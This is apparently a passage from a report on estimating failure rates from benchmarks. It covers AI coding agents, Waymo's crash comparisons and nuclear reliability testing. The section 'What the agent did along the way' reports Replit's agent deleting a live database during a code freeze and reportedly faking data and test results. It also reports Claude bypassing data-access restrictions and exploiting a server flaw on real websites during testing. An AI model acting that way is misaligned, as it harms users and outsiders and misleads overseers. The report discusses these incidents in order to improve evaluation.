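The effect of a stricter standard is easier to isolate, because people can judge the same code twice. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models wrote for 95 of the benchmark's problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and METR didn't tell them which patches were human-written.

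The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although all of them had once been good enough to merge. METR treated this as the best achievable result and divided the AI scores by it, so a raw acceptance rate of 34% became 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the agents' attempts was 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

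According to the published counts, the five models made 475 attempts between them, and 265 passed the tests, for an error rate of 44%. By the maintainers' standard, the same attempts had an error rate of about 79%, or 68% after the adjustment. Contamination and difficulty can't explain the gap, because neither the problems nor the patches changed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked a small sample of those patches, it found a valid one for only one of 27 issues.

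Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Higher test scores don't necessarily mean fewer of these faults. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of problems that passed the tests rose from 54% to 63%, but the share that maintainers would merge barely changed. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

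The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have raised the baseline and exaggerated the gap, but METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the 24-point gap should not be applied to the agents of late 2026. The evidence that the gap was widening is weak, and it disappears when only models that led the field at their release are compared.

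METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study, applied a stricter standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then checked 15 of its pull requests for faults in function, testing, documentation, formatting and general quality, and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

But only four of those 15 had passed the tests. Zero acceptances out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 50%, so this result doesn't conflict with the later one. METR estimated that those four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original developers had averaged 1.3 hours on each issue, so a pull request that fails this standard might still save a developer time.

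### What the agent did along the way

Maintainers judge the code that an agent hands over, but an agent can also do harm while producing it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted a live database. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and invented test results. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that Replit recovered the data.

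Tests like those in SWE-bench would not have caught the deletion. They check how the code behaves in an isolated copy of a project, where there is no customer data to lose. If the app's code had worked, the run would have counted as a success.

More recently, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases from the company's own testing in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, got around restrictions on access to data and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

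If an evaluator checks only whether an agent found the requested data, a run counts as a success even when the agent bypassed a restriction, the behaviour the evaluator would least want on a live system. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. To find agents that bypass restrictions before release, evaluators would need convincing copies of real websites and a record of everything the agent does on them.

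### When reweighting works

A firm can forecast an agent's error rate by putting its own task mix into the weighted sum. If the agent's benchmark error rates are 10% for small fixes and 40% for changes that span several files, and the firm's work is 30% small fixes and 70% multi-file changes, the forecast is 31%. The forecast is correct as long as only the task mix has changed.

Reweighting the benchmark results fails if the error rates within each kind of task change too. If poor documentation and unfamiliar code raise the two rates to 20% and 60%, the firm's overall error rate will be 48%, which no reweighting could have predicted.

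It also fails if the firm has a kind of task that the benchmark lacks. Suppose a fifth of its work consists of moving live customer data, which nobody has tested, and the agent's error rate on the rest is 31%. If s is the untested share and E is the error rate on everything else:

lowest possible error rate = (1 − s) × E

highest possible error rate = (1 − s) × E + s

The firm's overall rate could be between 25% and 45%. Failures in moving live data may also do the most damage, so the range in expected losses could be much wider.

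Dividing the tasks into narrower kinds helps only up to a point, because success rates also vary between projects. On some of the projects in SWE-bench Pro, every model that Deng and colleagues tested solved fewer than 10% of the problems, while on others some models solved more than half. An error rate for "bug fixes" is therefore an average over projects, and the benchmark doesn't include a firm's own codebase. Evaluators could estimate how far off a forecast might be by predicting each project's error rate from the others and comparing it with the actual rate.

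A stricter standard of success needs a different correction:

share of attempts that maintainers accept = share that pass the tests × share of those that maintainers accept

In METR's sample, 56% of attempts passed the tests, and maintainers accepted about 57% of those after the adjustment for human patches. That puts the share of acceptable attempts at about 32%, ignoring the few good patches that the tests reject. A firm that applies the 57% to a current agent assumes that the agent's code is as acceptable as that of models from 2024 and 2025, and that the firm's maintainers have the same standards as those of three Python projects. It would do better to have its maintainers review a random sample of the agent's patches that pass the firm's tests. A sample of 100 patches would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

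## Stated operating conditions in driving: Waymo's crash rates

To forecast an agent's error rate, a firm needs to know which conditions the tests covered and which conditions its own work involves. Driverless car companies have to write such conditions down, and one of them, Waymo, can now measure its failures over hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Its crash figures are unusually detailed, but they still depend heavily on where the cars drive and what counts as a failure.

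### What an operational design domain contains

SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions in which a system is designed to function. It can include limits on place, weather and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. One car's domain might be dry motorways in daylight, while another's might be every street in one city.

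A British specification, PAS 1883, and an international standard, ISO 34503, provide a common vocabulary for describing these domains. Both sort the conditions into three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Road types, lanes, junctions, tunnels, roadworks and other temporary structures |
| Environment | Rain, snow, fog, light, radio connections and satellite positioning |
| Moving elements | Density and type of traffic, emergency vehicles, the car's own speed |

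The designer states which of these the system can handle and within what limits. Waymo is a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), Waymo's domain in mid-2024 covered nearly all roads with speed limits up to 50 mph, except freeways and similar roads. The cars drove in fog and rain, but not when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeded set thresholds.

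A car's level of automation determines what it must do when it leaves its domain. A Level 3 car alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car, such as Waymo's, may have no one in that seat, so it has to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. Usually that means pulling over or, if there is nowhere to go, stopping in its lane. A Level 5 car would have no limits on its domain, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. The Level 3 and Level 4 responses work only if the car detects that it has left its domain, which it can fail to do if, for example, it classifies a closed lane as open.

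A domain also lists the conditions a system may meet but not how often each occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes attaching a probability to each entry and describing how the entries depend on each other, since snow and summer, for example, rarely occur together. That would turn the domain into an operational profile, from which testers could draw representative cases. Predicting an overall error rate from the domains proposed for AI agents in finance will require the same probabilities.

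### California's disengagement counts

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads to file annual disengagement reports. A disengagement happens when the car's system gives up control or the test driver takes over for safety. The companies also report their mileage, which totaled 23.4 million miles between 2020 and 2024, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The press ranked the companies by a single figure, miles driven per disengagement.

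In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with 13,219. But Baidu had only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles. With so few disengagements, Baidu's true figure could have been from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles.

Each company decided which takeovers to count, so more mileage would not have fixed the comparison. In early 2018, Apple counted every takeover, and its cars averaged roughly one disengagement per mile. In July it began counting only the takeovers it considered important, and the average became one every 2,005 miles.

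Companies also chose where to drive, so one that tested on quiet suburban roads would get a better figure than one that tested the same car in a city centre. The measure discouraged caution, because a test driver who took over at the first sign of trouble made the company look worse.

Early crash counts misled in the opposite direction. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that autonomous cars drove 42,017 miles per accident between 2014 and 2017, compared with about 500,000 for conventional cars. This makes autonomous cars look twelve times worse, but companies had to report damage of any amount, while human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 study, examined twelve of the early accidents and found that all happened at low speed near intersections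 and that the autonomous car was at fault in one.

IIHS later reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. If the same share applied to the early crashes, the autonomous cars would have driven about 190,000 miles per reportable accident. IIHS also notes that about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported. If the figure for conventional cars leaves those out, it should be closer to 250,000 miles, and the twelvefold gap would shrink to about 1.3. This calculation is rough because the 22% comes from later years and different cars, but it suggests that most of the gap came from differences in what was counted as an accident.

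### Building a fair human benchmark

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on a public page that it updates regularly. It counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and divides that count by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official traffic estimates from the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

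The two crash rates being compared also need the same unit. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A company that counts how many of its own cars crash has to compare its rate with the rate of crashed vehicles, which was 3.3 per million miles in the US in 2022. Using the national figure of 1.9 crashes per million miles instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

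People and companies report minor crashes very differently, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag or cause serious injury or death. For injury crashes, it assumes that people fail to report 32% of them and divides the reported human rate by 0.68. Waymo's latest result is 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and without the adjustment it would be about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities.

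The last adjustment is for where in a city the cars drive. Chen and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, divided each area into cells averaging 1.27 square kilometres and calculated:

human benchmark = sum over cells of (share of Waymo's miles in that cell × human crash rate there)

This adjustment uses the same weighted sum as for a task mix, with human crash rates as the error rates and Waymo's driving locations as the mix. It estimates how often people would crash if they drove where Waymo's cars do. In San Francisco, it raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, because Waymo's cars spent more of their time in parts of the city where people often crash. In Phoenix, it raised the rate from 4.31 to 4.91. For injury crashes, it raised the human rate by 38% in San Francisco, 19% in Phoenix and 34% in Los Angeles.

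Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the adjustment lowered the human benchmark. Without the adjustment, Waymo would have looked safer partly because its streets were quieter. As the service spread to the busier north-east of the city, the adjustment began to raise the benchmark, which now helps Waymo.

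If the 2024 multipliers still held, dropping the adjustment would reduce Waymo's latest advantage on injury crashes from 90% to about 86% in San Francisco and from 65% to about 54% in Los Angeles. Most of the advantage would therefore remain without adjusting for where the cars drive.

Crash rates also vary by time of day and are higher at night. Waymo's cars did 40.5% of their San Francisco driving between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Adjusting for this difference alone raised the human rate of injury crashes by 5%. Waymo leaves this adjustment out of its published comparison because most human mileage data are annual averages, so on this point the comparison slightly understates Waymo's advantage.

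### What the crash figures show

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and divides crashes into eleven types. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). They did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven types.

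Waymo's latest figures use the same methods and cover 271.3 million miles driven without a driver up to June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer.

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
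| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its cars crash less often in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but their advantage over people is smaller in Phoenix because people there crash far less. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the crashes that human drivers would have had. Without San Francisco, the headline figure of 82% falls to 73%. A city official predicting the effect of Waymo's arrival should therefore give more weight to the local human crash rate than to the headline figure.

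The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

Chance has little effect on the overall result. The cars had about 183 injury crashes, so the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85% if the human benchmark is exact. The reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death is less certain. Waymo puts it at 95%, or three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and the interval is about 85% to 99%. In Atlanta the reduction is 100%, but people would have had only about two such crashes there, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had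 a 15% chance of having none.

IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. This reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's cars did 4% worse than people.

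San Francisco thus has the largest reduction of the three big markets in Waymo's figures and the smallest in those from IIHS. Severity explains part of the difference, because IIHS included crashes without injuries. Location may also contribute. If the IIHS benchmark is a citywide average, applying the 1.38 multiplier from *Dynamic Benchmarks* would raise the reduction from 35% to about 53%. The IIHS calculation also uses only 64 crashes across four cities, so some of the remaining difference could be due to chance.

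### Which human drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Critics would prefer a stricter standard, such as a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on road safety as it is now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Old cars therefore account for little of the advantage, but the comparison can't separate out drunk or tired drivers.

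Professional drivers are another possible standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Over about a million miles, Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, but cars from Cruise, a rival company, had a much higher one. Waymo objects that there are no public, verifiable data on professional drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

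The gap between Waymo and Cruise is a good reason not to apply the 82% to driverless cars in general. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This comparison can show that relatively few of a company's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

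Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to injure, but this is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down by 82%. Waymo also counts injuries to pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

### How many miles would prove that driverless cars kill fewer people?

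Deaths are too rare for this kind of comparison to work easily. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate a low death rate. US drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher than F, the fleet has to drive far enough without a death to bring that chance down to 5%:

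miles needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F), or about 3 ÷ F

This gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Demonstrating more ambitious claims would take much longer.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
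| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the bottom row give an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed every distance in the two right-hand columns, which is more than enough to support claims about injuries and crashes. However, the national rates in the table are only a rough guide to rates on city streets.

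Waymo's mileage is borderline for judging its death rate. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives a more recent US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the first requirement to 250 million miles. Waymo has passed that, but the figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. One death would raise it to about 395 million miles and two to about 525 million. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison does not. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths, and it publishes no separate comparison for them.

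*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's calculation for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula. It hardly matters for the 11 billion either, because a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But it does matter for cars much safer than human drivers. If their death rate is 90% lower, RAND's formula gives only 70 million miles, less than the 275 million needed for a fleet that never kills anyone. An exact calculation gives about 435 million. If Waymo's cars are that much safer, the company could demonstrate it with less than twice its current mileage instead of billions of miles.

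Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's record is consistent with this, since it accumulated most of its miles by running a taxi service. Before release, developers have to rely on other evidence, such as simulations, catalogues of driving scenarios and safety cases like those the UL 4600 standard describes.

By the same arithmetic, showing with 95% confidence that an agent deletes a customer's database in at most one task in a million would take three million representative tasks without a deletion. The agent would also have to stay the same throughout. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, arguing that splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway. That is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last, but a less safe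 version would be slow to show up in the pooled figure.

### The closure on US Route 101

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". It had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May, and Waymo's fixes had not solved the problem.

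Waymo then paused its freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

None of this contradicts the 82%, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate analysis, although its researchers have extended the earlier human benchmarks to freeways for future assessments (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*). Even if the comparison had included freeways, these incidents would not have changed it, because a crash rate doesn't count a car that drives among road workers and happens to miss them. According to Waymo, the incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Fortune, November 2026).

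A dangerous condition can also be hard to see in an average when it does cause crashes. Suppose that one mile in a thousand passes through an unusual hazard, and that Waymo's injury crash rate there is 100 times its normal rate. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 80%, which is well within the range that different benchmarks could produce.

Three cars entering closures on the same road also suggests a repeatable failure. Waymo's cars share their software, so a layout that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but for more varied reasons. The operator can avoid a repeatable failure by keeping the system away from the condition that causes it, as with an agent that fails one task every time. California did this by removing freeways from the area where the cars may drive, instead of banning the cars altogether. The restriction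 is broader than the fault, since most freeway miles have no roadworks, but a car can't reliably avoid closures that it sometimes fails to recognise.

To decide when to lift the restriction, the department would need to know how often the cars fail when they meet a closure. Neither crashes per mile nor the number of incidents is enough to calculate that rate. The department would also need the number of closures the cars encountered, which Waymo's public figures don't include.

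## Nuclear safety: failures per demand and operator error by condition

California's regulators need a failure rate per road closure for Waymo's cars, and nuclear engineers need the same kind of figure for the systems that shut down reactors. A protection system monitors readings such as temperature and pressure, and if they reach dangerous levels, it inserts control rods to stop the chain reaction. It may go a year without needing to act, so failures per hour are a poor guide to whether it will work. Engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails when it has to act.

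If a reactor needs its protection system once a year and the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 1 in 1,000, the system will fail to shut the reactor down about once in 1,000 years. In a reactor that needs it ten times a year, the same system will fail about once in 100 years. An operator needs both the pfd and the number of demands per year to predict how often the system will fail.

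### The mix of demands

Like an agent's overall error rate, a pfd is a weighted sum. It weights the failure probability for each kind of demand, such as a failed pump or a burst pipe, by that kind's share of all demands. These shares make up the system's operational profile. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gave software developers a systematic way to work out this profile, so that they could spend most of their effort on the functions people use most. If a deadline cuts testing short, those functions have already had the most tests.

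That suits a telephone network better than a reactor, where the rarest demands may be the most dangerous. A kind of demand that makes up 0.05% of the profile will appear only about twice in 4,600 randomly chosen tests. Engineers can test rare kinds more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Wiesbrock proposes re-weighting the results by comparing each kind's share of the tests with its modelled probability in use.

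### How many tests without a failure?

The formula that gave 275 million miles for driverless cars also works here, with independent tests in place of miles. To claim with 99% confidence, instead of 95%, that the pfd is no higher than p, engineers need n tests without a failure:

n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 4.6 ÷ p

| Claim about the pfd | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
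|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The programming textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) also shows that demonstrating a tenfold lower failure rate takes about ten times as many tests. It recommends making tests run faster and making failures more likely to appear during them.

A system must be far more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One with a pfd of 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, would have only a 10% chance of completing 4,603 tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would need a pfd of about 1 in 44,000. A plan that tolerates some failures is fairer to such a system but requires more tests. By Wiesbrock's formula, estimating a pfd of 1 in 2,000 to within 0.0005 at 99% confidence would take about 13,300 tests.

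Assessors of reactor protection systems usually require zero failures in testing. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if the system fails, engineers take it offline, fix it and start again with a new sequence of demands. They can't carry over the earlier passes because the fix changed the software.

The arithmetic also assumes that the mix of tests matches the mix of real demands, that the checker notices every failure, and that developers have not seen the tests in advance. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the method to machine learning and considers systems that developers have already tuned with the aim of passing. If they tune a system on the test cases themselves, a clean result shows only that it can handle those cases.

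The independence of the tests is the hardest assumption to check. Ten thousand tests that differ only in trivial ways may amount to one test repeated ten thousand times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that for some systems, a very long run of passes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence, since it could mean the tests are correlated. This can't happen if the software is simple enough that it might have no faults.

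The possibility of having no faults also gives assessors a second source of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) divides the pfd into two factors:

pfd = chance that the software has a fault × chance that faulty software fails on a random demand

Careful development lowers the first factor. The aviation standard DO-178C, for example, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that a protection system has no faults and pessimistically assigns the other 30% to a pfd just above 1 in 10,000. If the tests are independent, about 37,500 passes in a row would make the assessor 99% sure that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. The table's figure of 46,050 expresses a different kind of confidence, which limits how often a bad system would pass but doesn't give the probability that this system is good.

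### When the demands change

A protection system might handle every common demand correctly but always fail on one rare kind, which makes up 0.05% of demands. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then 1 in 2,000, so a claim of "at most 1 in 1,000" is true. If ageing pipes raise the rare kind to 1% of demands, the pfd rises to 1 in 100 without any change to the software, which is ten times the claimed maximum.

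Engineers who know both profiles can limit how bad the new pfd could be, even if they don't know which demands the system fails on. Two simple limits follow from the weighted sum:

new pfd ≤ old pfd × largest value of (new share ÷ old share)

new pfd ≤ old pfd + fraction of demands that has moved from one kind to another

In the example, the rare kind's share has grown 20-fold and 0.95% of demands have moved. Applied to the claim of 1 in 1,000, the first limit gives 1 in 50 and the second gives about 1 in 95, which is close to the true value of 1 in 100.

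Extra tests can tighten these limits if they target the right demands. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) presents a method that finds the parts of a profile where a change in use would raise the risk most, then assigns extra tests to them. Here the first extra test of the rare demand would reveal the fault. If a sounder system passed 459 such tests, its failure rate on that demand would be at most 1 in 100, at 99% confidence. Even if the rare demand made up 1% of all demands, it could then add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the pfd.

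The first limit fails completely when a new kind of demand appears, because that kind's old share was zero. This happened to the Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, in June 1996. The unit that tracked its position and motion ran software from Ariane 4, which converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum of 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path the number stayed well below that maximum, so engineers had left the conversion unprotected. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, and the number overflowed.

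The rocket's backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. Engineers had not tested the units against Ariane 5's flight path. Ariane 4's successful flights could not have revealed the problem, however many there had been, because none produced such a large number. The calculation had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the developers had kept it because it worked on Ariane 4.

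### From Sizewell B to one failure in a billion hours

Assessors set a target probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) puts the number of test demands needed for such a target at between 10,000 and 100,000. If every test passes, 10,000 tests give about 63% confidence that the system meets the target, and 46,050 give 99%. At one simulated demand a minute, 46,050 tests would take 32 days, so testing to this target is demanding but feasible.

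Some targets are too strict to verify by testing. Regulators have asked for failure probabilities as low as one in a billion per hour for critical aircraft software. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 525,000 years on one computer or 525 years on a thousand computers running continuously.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that ultrahigh dependability requirements often lie near or beyond what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A clean record proves little. If an assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, a system that has run without failure for any length of time, such as a year, has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failure.

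Combining several programs doesn't make it easier to show that a system rarely fails. Suppose three teams each write a program with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and an accident happens only if all three fail together. The chance of an accident is one in a billion only if the failures are independent, and programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. To show that joint failures are that rare, engineers would have to test the combination for as long as they would test a single program with the same failure rate.

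Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalling that the requirement of one failure in a billion had prompted their original paper. Scientific evidence can justify only relatively modest levels of reliability, as Littlewood (2000) also argued in *The problems of assessing software reliability*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of software, but also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

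### Rare demands and continuous control

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each with two numerical targets. One is for systems that have to act at most once a year, such as a reactor's shutdown system. The other is for systems that act more often or control something continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls.

| Level | Rare demands: failures per demand | Frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
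|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. A system with one demand a year and a pfd of 1 in 10,000 fails about once in 10,000 years, or 88 million hours.

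The standard separates the two cases because their failures become dangerous in different ways. A flight-control failure is dangerous at once. A shutdown valve can seize up and stay that way for months without harming anyone, provided that maintenance staff find the fault before the next demand. Its average pfd depends on how often they test it:

average pfd ≈ (hidden failures per year × years between tests) ÷ 2

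The formula divides by two because a hidden fault has existed for half of the interval, on average, by the time a test finds it. If a valve develops a hidden fault once a century, testing it every four years gives a pfd of 2%, and testing it every year gives 0.5%.

Some tests find only some faults. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) distinguishes full overhauls from partial checks, such as looking at a valve or moving it part of the way. If a partial check every six months finds 60% of the valve's possible faults and a full test every four years finds the rest, the pfd is about 0.95%. In the paper's own example, spacing the same number of partial tests better reduced the average pfd by about 10%.

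This formula is for equipment that wears out. Unchanged software doesn't deteriorate between demands, so its probability of failure on demand depends on which demands arrive. Testing it every month with the same inputs would add almost no information.

### Estimating how often operators make mistakes

When a reactor shuts down in an emergency, its operators often have to diagnose the cause and follow long procedures to keep it cool. Risk analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely the operators are to fail. Real accidents are too rare to supply an error rate, so the analysts start with a typical, or nominal, error probability for the type of task and adjust it for the conditions.

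THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) divides a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and gives each a nominal probability from tables. HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) starts with a broader type of task and lets the analyst decide how strongly each adverse condition applies. For example, a shortage of time can multiply the error probability by up to 11, and an analyst who thinks it applies at half strength multiplies by 6.

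SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is simpler. It starts from 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, then multiplies by eight factors. Suppose a crew has to diagnose a leak under these conditions:

| Factor | Rating | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Complexity | Moderate | 2 |
| Displays and controls | Poor | 10 |
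| The other five factors, including time and training | Normal | 1 |

The product of the multipliers is 40, which would turn 1% into 40%. With a few more adverse factors, this method could produce a probability above 100%. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a corrected formula:

error probability = (nominal × product) ÷ (nominal × (product − 1) + 1)

This gives 0.4 ÷ 1.39, or about 29%. The correction effectively multiplies the odds of an error, rather than its probability, by 40, and odds have no upper limit.

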